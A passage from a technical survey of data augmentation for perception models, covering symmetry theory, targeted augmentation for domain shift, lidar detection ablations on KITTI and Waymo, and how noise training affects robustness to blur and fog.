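Suppose a detector has a loss of 1.0 on a recorded scene and 0.6 on its mirror image. Without augmentation, the scene's contribution to training depends on which of the two versions the vehicle happened to meet. With augmentation it is 0.8 either way. If the symmetry holds, averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged, and the variance splits into two parts:

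Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

Augmentation removes the variation within orbits. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging an estimator over orbits leaves its bias unchanged and does not increase its variance.

Symmetry can reduce the number of training examples needed only by a limited factor. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, show that building in a finite symmetry group effectively multiplies the number of samples by the size of the group. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that, asymptotically, no larger gain is possible. The symmetry group of a flip has two elements, so using it is worth at most doubling the dataset. Both results concern kernel methods, a classical way of fitting smooth functions, with the symmetry built in exactly. A neural network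 trained on flipped scenes is only approximately symmetric and may gain less.

Many driving augmentations are not exact symmetries of the data. Flipping a scene puts traffic on the other side of the road, and enlarging it raises the lidar's height above the ground. Chen and colleagues show that averaging over transformed copies still lowers variance in such cases but adds bias, so augmentation can hurt. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) bound the gap between training error and error on new data by three terms: the distance between original and augmented data, the model's dependence on individual training examples, and its sensitivity to the random choice of transformation. Stronger transformations reduce the dependence on individual examples but increase the other two terms, which favours moderate settings.

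This account does not apply to noise. A jittered scan is always noisier than the original, so no symmetry relates the two, and Chen and colleagues treat noise separately. The usual explanation for the effects of noise involves the image frequencies a network relies on.

Even for flips, symmetry only partly explains why augmentation helps. In one experiment in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022), a network learned to recognise rotated copies of ten photographs. Adding flips and crops improved recognition at new angles, crops by a wide margin, even though no rotation can produce a mirrored or cropped photograph.

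### Why symmetry does not connect two domains

The results on variance and sample size apply to new data from the same distribution as the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that any method for a new domain has to assume that something stays the same across domains, because no test data are available to check this. Mirror symmetry stays much the same from city to city, but it is rarely what a detector gets wrong. A detector can treat a car and its mirror image alike and still misjudge the size of cars in another country.

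Learned invariance also weakens away from the training data. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), networks trained on shifted copies of small photographs became less sensitive to shifts mainly for images prepared in the same way as the training images. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports a little more transfer, with rotation invariance learned through augmentation carrying over mildly to out-of-distribution images. That paper recommends building invariance into the network where it is critical.

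Theory does offer guarantees for one kind of domain change, where the test data differ from the training data by a transformation from some class. For this case, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, derive learning rules that guard against the worst transformation in the class. Switching to a coarser lidar comes fairly close to this case, since deleting scan lines roughly imitates the new sensor, but nobody can write down a transformation that turns driving data from Karlsruhe into data from Singapore.

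### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues classify features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all domains. In one of their examples, a network identifies animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, and each camera is a domain.

| Feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label across all domains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal itself |
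| Noise | No | No | The direction it faces |
| Domain-dependent and robust | Yes | Yes | Habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Domain-dependent and spurious | Yes | No | Two trees in the background or three |

Across all possible cameras, the number of trees in view does not indicate the species. But if a dataset has only a handful of cameras, and the two that record elephants both happen to show three trees, a network can learn to associate three trees with elephants. Breaking this association would take more cameras, not just more photographs from the same ones.

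Generic augmentation, such as flipping an image, changes only noise features. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including an animal's habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features and keeps the robust ones, for example by moving an elephant to a different patch of savanna.

### The linear model and its bounds

To compare the three, Gao and colleagues analyse linear regression. Each domain has hidden attributes μ_robust and μ_spu, whose components follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Each example from that domain shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is greater than 1 when examples from one domain resemble each other more than they resemble examples from elsewhere. The label is

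y = β_obj · x_obj + β · μ_robust + ε,

where x_obj stands for the object features and ε for random error. There are p_robust robust and p_spu spurious dimensions, p in total, and D training domains with unlimited examples from each.

The quantity of interest is the excess risk, the expected squared error in new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. All the bounds share the factor

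C = τ²‖β‖² γ² / (1 + γ²).

Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation when there are fewer domains than domain-dependent dimensions:

excess risk ≥ C (1 − D/p).

In the proof, each domain provides a single point in a space of p dimensions, so D domains leave p − D directions unexplored. These directions are random and contain, on average, a share 1 − D/p of the squared length of β. Training therefore cannot recover that share. The fitted model assigns some of the habitat's weight to details that happened to accompany the habitat.

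The same bound holds for generic augmentation. With unlimited examples, the model has already learned to ignore noise features, so randomising them does not change the fitted model.

For targeted augmentation, Theorem 2 gives an upper bound:

excess risk ≤ C [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) ln(4D p_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)].

Here r is any number between 0 and 1 for which D exceeds 2(p_robust + 2) ln(4D p_robust)/(1 − r)². The bound no longer depends on the number of spurious dimensions and falls roughly as (ln D)/D.

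According to Theorem 4, the excess risk with domain-invariant augmentation equals C regardless of the number of domains, because the model can no longer use the habitat.

For example, with γ² = 10, 5 robust dimensions, 500 spurious dimensions and r = 0.2, the condition for Theorem 2 requires more than about 181 training domains, so 200 domains are enough. In units of τ²‖β‖², C is then 10/11, or 0.909.

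| Augmentation | Calculation | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 0.909 × (1 − 200/505) | At least 0.55 |
| Targeted | 0.909 × (0.005 + 0.0645) | At most 0.06 |
| Domain-invariant | 0.909 | 0.91 |

The best possible model has an error of 0.09 in the same units because its input contains only a noisy version of the attributes. Random error in the labels adds to this. Without targeted augmentation, a developer would need at least 470 domains to reduce the excess risk to the 0.06 in the table.

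Theorem 3 combines the two bounds into a general guarantee that targeted augmentation does better, but for these values the guarantee holds only for 240 to 311 domains. That range is narrower than necessary, since the bounds in the table already don't overlap at 200 domains. In simulations, Gao and colleagues also found a substantial gap outside the range.

In the simulations, generic augmentation brought no improvement with 100,000 training examples in total, as predicted, but with 5,000 it reduced the error in both the training domains and new ones. A model trained on few examples can memorise each one by its noise features, and generic augmentation prevents this. With fewer than 1,000 training domains, the error in new domains was still well above that of targeted augmentation. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat no augmentation in the small-sample simulations when there were few training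 domains.

With few training domains, targeted augmentation had slightly higher error on new examples from those domains, because spurious features help prediction there.

### Camera traps, pathology slides and bird calls

Gao and colleagues then tested the idea on three real datasets, with an augmentation designed for each:

- For camera traps, with 243 training cameras, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto an empty background from a camera that had also recorded its species.
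- For pathology slides, where the network has to recognise tumours, they varied the colours of the tissue stain, which differ between hospitals.
- For bird calls, with nine training microphones, they pasted each call into another recording from the same region and varied the colours of the spectrogram (an image of the sound's frequencies over time) to imitate different microphone settings.

The table gives scores on unseen cameras, hospitals and microphones. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages over the species.

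| Dataset and score | No augmentation | Best generic augmentation | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Pathology slides, accuracy | 65.2 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Bird calls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The best generic augmentations clearly helped, which agrees with the small-sample simulations better than with Theorem 1, but others did harm. SpecAugment, which hides strips of the spectrogram, lowered the bird-call score on new microphones from 27.8 to 22.8. It raised the score on familiar microphones from 70.0 to 71.4, so a developer who tested only on those would have kept the augmentation.

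Gao and colleagues also tested whether the habitat mattered by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls into recordings from any region. This scored 34.7 on the animal images and 33.7 on the bird calls, 1.8 and 4.1 points below the targeted versions, so keeping the robust features helped, as the theory predicts. But indiscriminate pasting still beat no augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points, whereas the linear model with unlimited data would rank domain-invariant augmentation last. Randomising backgrounds therefore accounts for more of the gain than preserving the habitat does.

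The largest gain was on pathology slides, but it also had the narrowest test. The dataset covers five hospitals. Three supplied the training data, one was used to choose settings, and only one was left for the test. The stain augmentation came from earlier work by biomedical researchers who already knew that staining varies between laboratories. The results therefore show what augmentation can achieve when developers know which feature will change, but they are much weaker evidence of how it performs when developers have to guess.

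### Applying the scheme to driving

None of these experiments involves vehicles, so the following is an inference. A left-right flip is generic, since cars face left and right in every city. It should help when labelled scans are scarce, but once scans are plentiful it should do little for a new city. The exception is the side of the road people drive on, which a flip does change.

Beam count is a spurious feature because it varies between domains but doesn't affect how many cars are on the street. Beam downsampling would then be a targeted augmentation for a change of sensor. Echo strength also seems to be spurious, since the network that Sanchez and colleagues trained without it transferred better.

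If every object and every scan comes from Karlsruhe and the same lidar, ground-truth sampling varies the scene but nothing that distinguishes Karlsruhe from other places. For transfer, it is therefore closer to a generic augmentation than to pasting animals onto new backgrounds, although both methods paste objects into new scenes.

Car size is hard to categorise because it helps distinguish cars from lorries in every country, but the typical size varies by country. Erasing it would discard useful information. Random object scaling also changes the label, unlike the augmentations in the linear model, so the theorems do not cover it.

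### What the linear model leaves out, and newer theory

The linear model assumes that training and test domains come from the same distribution, and its bounds apply to the average new domain. But companies do not choose cities at random, and safety engineers also care about the worst city. The model also assumes that augmentation reproduces the full range of the spurious feature across all domains. Thinning lidar scans from 64 beams to 32 covers two sensors, but the next sensor may have a different field of view.

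Most driving datasets also have only one sensor setup. A network trained on such a dataset fails on a new sensor because it has seen objects at only one point density. Beam downsampling is still a sensible remedy, but Theorem 1 does not describe this problem, because beam count never varies in training and so cannot correlate with particular labels the way trees did with elephants.

Later work supports the emphasis on the number of domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that in the worst case every learning algorithm needs many training domains, even with unlimited data from each. When the domains agree only weakly about the labels, halving the error takes about four times as many domains. They also trained networks on coloured digits, with a different link between colour and label in each domain. Ordinary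 training reached an accuracy of 67.0 percent with 4 domains, 72.3 percent with 10 and 74.4 percent with 192, close to the 75 percent ceiling set by random errors in the labels. Cities differ in far more ways than these domains, which differed in a single number.

Augmentation can substitute for some of the missing domains. According to *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), knowing every transformation that preserves the label is equivalent to having sufficient and diverse training domains. In practice, developers know only a few of these transformations.

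Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offer a rival explanation. They bound the error on unseen domains in terms of the model's complexity, and recommend ordinary training with regularisation (limits on complexity), tuned by leaving out one training domain at a time. If they are right, a generic augmentation could help in new domains simply by making memorisation harder. The small-sample simulations are consistent with this, so the two explanations conflict mainly when data are abundant.

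Augmentation can also spread errors in the labels. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive conditions under which this happens, and conclude that augmentation makes learning less certain in general. That general conclusion goes further than their evidence, because it rests on upper bounds that become looser with augmentation, and a looser upper bound does not imply a larger error.

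Two follow-ups keep the four kinds of feature but are meant to rely less on hand-designed augmentation. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) alters both pixels and image frequencies, and *D-GAP* (2025) sets how strong the changes are based on the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity shows which features a model uses but not whether those features will still predict the label elsewhere, so some knowledge of the target conditions is still necessary.

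The linear model also has no pretraining, whereas many networks are first trained on large image collections. Gao and colleagues repeated two of their tests with CLIP, a large model that OpenAI had trained on images and text. Targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on pathology slides from 96.0 to 97.1 and its camera-trap score from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without augmentation, CLIP outperformed the smaller augmented networks on both tests. The variety of the pretraining data seems to matter more than the quantity. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP was trained on web images from a single domain, either natural images or renditions such as drawings, its performance on other domains fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs.

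## Gains measured on the training dataset itself

The standard lidar augmentations began as a remedy for small datasets. *VoxelNet* (2017), which introduced an early lidar detector, used fewer than 4,000 training scans and described overfitting as inevitable. To reduce it, *VoxelNet* perturbed single objects and scaled and rotated whole scans.

Researchers usually test one of these operations by training the same detector with and without it and scoring both versions on held-out scans from the same dataset. A higher score shows that the detector overfits less to its training scenes. It doesn't show that the operation helps in another city or season or with another sensor, because the held-out scans come from the same recording campaign. The effect can even reverse in new conditions, as it did with SpecAugment on bird calls.

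### One operation at a time on KITTI

Hahner and colleagues trained the detector PointPillars on 3,712 KITTI scans and tested it on 3,769 others, counting only cars. KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard by their height in the camera image and how much of them is hidden or cut off. Without augmentation, the AP was 59.29 for moderate cars and 55.94 for hard ones. The table shows how individual augmentations changed these scores.

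| Operation | Setting | Moderate cars | Hard cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the scan | Up to ±90° | +10.73 | +10.90 |
| Scaling the scan | ±5% | +6.96 | +5.43 |
| Flipping the scan | Half of all scans | +6.93 | +7.58 |
| Shifting the scan | 0.2 m | +6.64 | +5.62 |
| Turning single objects | Up to ±9° | +4.66 | +4.09 |
| Scaling single objects | ±5% | +3.99 | +3.18 |
| Scaling single objects | ±25% | +1.09 | −1.49 |
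| Ground-truth sampling | Up to 5 cars | +2.86 | +2.83 |
| Moving single objects | 0.25 m | +0.52 | −0.24 |
| Moving single objects | 1 m | −0.33 | −2.02 |

The best combination added 19.20 points for cars rated moderate in difficulty, compared with 17.72 for the original PointPillars recipe. Except for moving single objects, it used every operation in the table, mostly at mild settings. It also left cars rated hard out of the training labels. The separate gains of its main operations sum to about 41 points, so their effects largely overlap.

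Ground-truth sampling is the exception, because it helped more when combined with other operations. Pasting up to 15 cars into each scan added 2.39 points on its own, 4.15 on top of rotation, and 6.66 on top of the rest of the original PointPillars recipe. This is probably because the pasted cars are exact copies, which a network can memorise unless other operations vary them.

Small differences in these results mean little. Hahner and colleagues trained each version three times and reported the run with the best score on moderate cars. For easy cars, pasting up to 10, 15 and 20 cars changed the AP by +1.29, −0.19 and +1.72, which looks like chance. They also chose the best combination on the same scans they used to report its score, so that score is probably slightly too high.

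In *About the Ambiguity of Data Augmentation for 3D Object Detection*, Reuse, Simon and Sick (2021) tested four networks on two datasets and found that the benefits of augmentation depended strongly on both the network and the dataset. The KITTI ranking is therefore a poor guide to which operations to use elsewhere, even though the KITTI findings were expected to hold for other lidar datasets.

### Why moving single objects did not help

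Moving objects by 1 metre lowered the score by 0.33 points, which is too small a loss to count as evidence by itself. But the scores fell steadily as the shifts grew. With typical shifts of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre, the score for hard cars changed by +1.14, −0.24, −1.35 and −2.02 points. The largest setting matters in practice because Yan and colleagues use it in their recipe.

One possible explanation is point density, since a moved car keeps its original number of lidar points. However, the error is small for a shift of 1 metre. A car moved from 20 to 21 metres should lose 9 percent of its lidar points, and one moved from 40 to 41 metres only 5 percent. The mismatch is greatest for nearby cars, which tend to be the easy ones, yet the score for easy cars fell by only 0.77 points.

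Shifting the whole scan is a better test because it causes the same density error. A 0.2-metre shift of the whole scan raised the score by 6.64 points, while shifting objects separately by 0.25 metres raised it by 0.52. On the Waymo data, Leng and colleagues got their best result, a gain of 7.3 points, by shifting the whole scan horizontally, typically by 3.3 metres. A car moved from 20 to 23.3 metres away has about a third more lidar points than a real car at that distance would. Density errors of this size evidently do not stop an augmentation from helping.

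Hu and Waslander moved pasted objects to twice their original distance and corrected the point density. They compared this with ordinary ground-truth sampling, which leaves objects at their original distances. Averaged over five training runs, the AP of the detector PV-RCNN on moderate KITTI cars rose from 84.50 to 84.79. Beyond 25 metres the gain exceeded 0.7 points. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from correcting the density rather than from moving the objects.

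Hahner and colleagues suggest instead that a detector uses the relation between an object and the ground, which moving the object destroys. Their random shifts include height, and at the 1-metre setting about a third of the cars would end up more than a metre above or below their proper level. They also tested removing the ground by deleting the lowest points in every scan, in both training and testing. The AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell by 1.51 when they deleted 5 percent of the points and by 3.83 when they deleted 15 percent.

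This explanation fits the results better than density does, but it is presented as a hypothesis. Deleting the lowest points can also remove the wheels and lower bodywork of cars. Partly hidden cars may be another problem, because a car that is moved sideways no longer matches the shadow of the object that hid it. Testing horizontal and vertical shifts separately would help distinguish these causes.

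### Searching for settings automatically

Testing one operation at a time does not show which combination works best, and testing every combination takes a lot of compute. Five settings with four values each would require training 1,024 detectors.

Cheng, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving 3D Object Detection through Progressive Population Based Augmentation*, automated the search for the 29 settings of eight augmentation operations. They trained 16 copies of a detector in parallel with different settings. After each round, copies of the better detectors replaced the weaker ones, and the software changed the settings of a few operations. By their count, this took 256 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 8,000 for training 1,000 detectors with random settings. Most of the random settings did worse on KITTI pedestrians and cyclists than settings chosen by hand.

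The search tended to weaken augmentation as training progressed. On the Waymo data, the largest rotation fell from 45 degrees to 24 for PointPillars and to 31 for StarNet, another lidar detector. Cheng and colleagues concluded that milder augmentation towards the end of training helps. But their search was limited to rotations of at most 45 degrees, and Leng and colleagues later found that rotations of up to 180 degrees worked best on the same dataset.

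Leng and colleagues reduced the search to two settings, a shared probability p and a shared strength m. Their method, LidarAugment, works as follows:

1. For each of ten operations, they train a detector with that operation alone and find its best probability and strength.
2. They rescale each operation so that its own best values correspond to p = 0.5 and m = 5.
3. They switch on all ten operations and search only over p and m.

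For translation, the best values were a probability of 0.7 and a typical shift of 3.3 metres, so the method sets the probability to 1.4 × p and the shift to 0.66 × m metres. If m = 3 performs best in the second search, the shift falls to 1.98 metres and the other operations weaken too. This scaling works if the best settings for single operations stay in roughly the right proportion when all ten run together.

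The count of two settings excludes the work of the first step, where the grid of values for translation alone has 24 combinations. The scales also depend on the dataset, so Leng and colleagues had to set them again for nuScenes.

They compared LidarAugment with other recipes on UPillars, an updated version of PointPillars. The table gives the AP on held-out Waymo drives.

| Augmentation | Settings | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
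|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.0 | 62.4 |
| Rotation and flip | 3 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| Rotation, flip, scaling and point drop | 5 | 72.1 | 72.3 |
| Search by Cheng and colleagues | 29 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| LidarAugment | 2 | 77.1 | 77.5 |

Rotation and flips account for two thirds of the gain on vehicles. Rotation alone, with a well-chosen range, reached an average of 73.3 over the two classes, compared with 72.1 from the 29-setting search. The range of values allowed in a search can therefore matter more than the search method.

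Methods for ordinary images have also moved away from searching for augmentation policies. According to *Ctrl-A* (2026), early methods searched for whole policies, whereas RandAugment picks operations at random and applies them at one shared strength. A later method removed the search entirely. LidarAugment uses a shared strength, as RandAugment does, but random settings are riskier for point clouds, where a poorly chosen range can seriously hurt performance.

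### Whether the gains shrink as data grow

Cheng and colleagues measured how the benefit of augmentation depends on the amount of data by training PointPillars on subsets of the Waymo training data and scoring each model on the same validation set.

| Share of training drives | Cars, no augmentation | Cars, searched augmentation | Gain for cars | Gain for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.5 | 54.2 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
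| 30% | 49.5 | 57.6 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 58.7 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The gain for cars fell by more than half but did not disappear. Training with augmentation on 30 percent of the drives gave about the same score as training without it on all of them.

The variety of the training scans mattered as well as their number. When Cheng and colleagues took 10 percent of single scans from across the dataset instead of 10 percent of whole drives, the score for cars without augmentation was 52.4 instead of 42.5. Scans from one drive show many of the same vehicles repeatedly. Augmenting the few drives raised the score only slightly more than spreading the same number of scans over many drives.

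Leng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this decline. LidarAugment added 19.1 points for vehicles on the full Waymo dataset, about as much as the best combination added on KITTI, which has roughly a twentieth as many scenes. The two studies used different detectors and augmentations, but larger networks can also overfit even large datasets. With the four-operation recipe, a larger version of UPillars fitted the training data much better than the smaller one but scored lower on vehicles, 69.3 against 72.1. With LidarAugment, the larger version scored higher, 79.5 against 77.1. So the benefit of augmentation depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the network, and developers who enlarge both may need augmentation as much as before.

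Detectors that already use a good augmentation recipe have less to gain. LidarAugment raised SWFormer's AP from 79.4 to 80.9 on vehicles and from 82.9 to 84.4 on pedestrians. A developer tuning an existing recipe can more realistically expect gains of this size than the 19.1 points gained over no augmentation.

Very small datasets can also limit what augmentation achieves. *Part-Aware Data Augmentation for 3D Object Detection in Point Cloud* reports that its method, using 40 percent of the KITTI training scans, matched the baseline trained on all of them. As the data shrank further, the augmented detector lost accuracy faster than the baseline but stayed ahead. The paper attributes the faster loss to having too few unaltered objects left to learn from, and suggests that milder settings might help.

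Newer results are mixed. *MonoPlace3D* (2025) inserts rendered objects into nuScenes camera images at positions that a trained network predicts are plausible. The table gives the detector's AP, averaged over classes.

| Share of nuScenes data | Without inserted objects | With inserted objects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.1 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 23.1 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 31.0 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
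| 100% | 34.3 | 37.1 | 2.8 |

The gain in points did not shrink, though it fell from 15 to 8 percent of the baseline score. It depended heavily on the quality of the rendering, since two other rendering methods using the same positions added only 0.1 and 0.3 points on the full dataset. Inserting new objects also tests something different from flipping or rotating recorded ones, because it can add appearances that the recordings lack.

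For lidar, *GASP* (2025) tests augmentation in pre-training, where a network learns from unlabelled scans before its main task. Rotation helped consistently at limits from 5 to 45 degrees, while translation and jitter did not help meaningfully. Rotation's advantage thus extends beyond detectors trained on labelled boxes, though the useful range varies. The final limit in *GASP* was 20 degrees, compared with the 180 that suited UPillars.

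Current practice also varies. *PointSlice* (2025), a lidar detector, uses ground-truth sampling, flips, rotations of up to 45 degrees, scaling and translation on Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset. *AevaScenes* (2026), which introduces a long-range lidar dataset, trains its reference detectors without geometric changes or pasted objects, but trains one of its segmentation networks with rotation, scaling, flips and jitter. These choices show what developers consider worthwhile, but not how much it helps.

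In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) used a larger dataset, of a million radar samples, to train a network to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. They tested it at separate locations, but with the same type of radar and in daylight and fair weather, as in training. Removing all augmentation raised the test loss, a measure of prediction error, by 5.9 percent. Ten times as much data lowered the loss by about 20 percent, so augmentation helped as much as using roughly 1.8 times as much data.

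## Noise and blur: what carries over to other image corruptions

To test whether augmentation prepares a network for lower-quality images than those in the training dataset, researchers artificially corrupt the test images. For example, they train one network on noisy images and another on clean ones, then score both on corruptions neither has seen, such as blur, simulated fog and low contrast.

Most of this work uses photographs of single objects instead of street scenes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the two standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet-C (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Each applies 15 corruptions at five severities. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. The score is accuracy, the percentage of images the network classifies correctly.

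### Why noise training can help with blur and hurt in fog

The usual explanation relies on spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different widths. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, such as from bright sky to dark road, and high frequencies describe fine detail such as edges and textures. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail at much lower noise levels than it hides broad shapes. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

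Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency. They call the result a Fourier heat map and produce it as follows:

1. They take a wave pattern U with a single frequency and direction, scaled to a length of 1.
2. They add it to each test image X, giving X′ = X + r v U, where v sets the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random.
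3. They record the network's error rate on the altered images.
4. They repeat this for every frequency and direction and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A network with ordinary training made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad changes in brightness, which fog and low contrast alter.

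Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C fit this explanation. All networks were also trained with flips and crops. The noise had a standard deviation σ of up to 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1. AutoAugment is a varied mix of image transformations previously tuned for accuracy on clean images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
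| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered accuracy in fog by 18 points. It also lowered accuracy under motion blur, even though motion blur removes fine, high-frequency detail, so frequency does not explain every result. Fog and motion blur are among the corruptions most likely to affect a car's camera.

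Two experiments that did not use noisy training images also support this explanation. Yin and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of the network's input, which raised accuracy from 72.7 to 89.3 percent under Gaussian blur but lowered it from 90.0 to 81.9 percent in fog. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) penalised rapid variation in the output of the network's first layer. This reduced the average error on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C from 40.9 to 35.9 percent, but increased errors on clean images and on images with fog or altered brightness or contrast.

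### Why fog-like noise made fog worse

Frequency alone does not determine whether training with noise prepares a network for fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly simulated fog changed each frequency and generated random noise with the same strengths. Training with this noise cut accuracy from 96.1 to 90.9 percent in the mildest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent in the most severe, even though the heat map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

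Networks may learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry most of their information at low frequencies. The structure of the corruption probably matters too. Lowering contrast by a factor a changes a pixel from I to a(I − m) + m, where m is the image's mean. The change is (a − 1)(I − m), a weakened negative copy of the image, so every shape stays where it was. Fog also weakens the contrast of existing shapes. Random waves of the same strength instead add new light and dark patches unrelated to the scene.

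Saikia and colleagues therefore train one network with contrast changes, rather than random waves, to handle low-frequency corruptions. They train a separate network with noise and blur to handle high-frequency corruptions, then average the two networks' predictions.

Variety in training seems to help more than matching frequencies. AutoAugment reached 94.6 percent accuracy in fog and 95.3 percent under low contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the test. When they instead trained on 12 corruptions and tested on one they had left out, accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 72.7 to 94.5 percent, probably because the training set included other kinds of blur. In fog, it rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 percent, less than AutoAugment reached.

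### The dispute over Gaussian noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with well-tuned Gaussian noise also improves accuracy on other corruptions. They took ResNet-50, a common image network, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on batches of half clean and half noisy images. The best noise level was very strong, at σ = 0.5. Average accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 percent.

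The results for individual corruptions explain much of the disagreement. Accuracy rose from 27 to 38 under glass blur, from 45 to 55 on pixelated images and from 39 to 43 under motion blur. It fell from 46 to 44 in fog and stayed at 39 under low contrast. The large gains came from corruptions that destroy fine detail, as the frequency explanation predicts. ImageNet-C contains more of these than fog-like corruptions, so its average can rise while accuracy in fog falls.

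But estimates of how much noise training harms performance in fog differ between studies. The table includes an experiment by Ford and colleagues that Rusak and colleagues later repeated with their own method. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy first without noise training, then with it.

| Experiment | Network | Noisy training images | Clean | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | All, σ from 0 to 0.4 | 76.2 → 74.3 | 57.2 → 47.4 | 44.5 → 35.8 |
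| Ford and colleagues | InceptionV3 | All, σ from 0 to 0.4 | 75.9 → 74.2 | 52.4 → 52.3 | 35.9 → 35.8 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Half, σ = 0.5 | 76.1 → 75.9 | 46 → 44 | 39 → 39 |
| Rusak and colleagues | InceptionV3 | Half, σ = 0.5 | 77.2 → 77.9 | 42.2 → 43.6 | 41.0 → 43.3 |

Leaving half of the images clean probably helps, because fine detail remains useful for recognizing them. It can't be the whole explanation, since Ford and colleagues added noise to every image and lost almost no accuracy in fog. The type of network seems to matter too. In the last two rows, which differ only in the network, noise training lowered accuracy in fog by about 2 points for ResNet-50 but raised it by 1.4 for InceptionV3. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network, which worked better in their tests than training from scratch with noise. No two rows differ only in the share of clean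 images, the noise level or the starting point, so their separate effects remain unknown.

The accuracies in different rows are also hard to compare. The published ImageNet-C files have an extra round of JPEG compression, which Yin and colleagues avoided by corrupting the images in memory. The extra compression is probably the main reason an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57.2 in fog in their test but only 46 in Rusak and colleagues' test. That difference is larger than the effect of noise training in any row.

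*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds noise only inside a randomly placed square and leaves the rest of each image clean. On a ResNet-50, training with noise over the whole image raised the error in fog by 7.3 percent and under low contrast by 5.1 percent, relative to the error after training without noise. Training with patch noise lowered these errors by 2.2 and 4.4 percent. When the low frequencies were filtered out of the images, leaving only fine detail, the network trained with patch noise classified them about as well as one with ordinary training, while the network trained with whole-image noise did much worse.

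The comparison also involved different noise levels because Lopes and colleagues chose settings that kept clean accuracy high, which limited whole-image noise to σ = 0.1 but allowed σ up to 1.0 in patches. Most of the benefit was still in handling noise. Average error on ImageNet-C fell by 12.8 percent relative to ordinary training, but the average without the noise corruptions fell by only 3.1 percent.

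Their object detection test is closer to driving. They trained a detector on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and scored it by AP averaged over several thresholds for the overlap between predicted and true boxes.

| Training | AP, clean images | AP for small objects, clean images | AP, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 33.2 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Flips and whole-image noise | 29.3 | 13.1 | 26.1 |
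| Flips and noise in patches | 34.2 | 16.1 | 26.1 |

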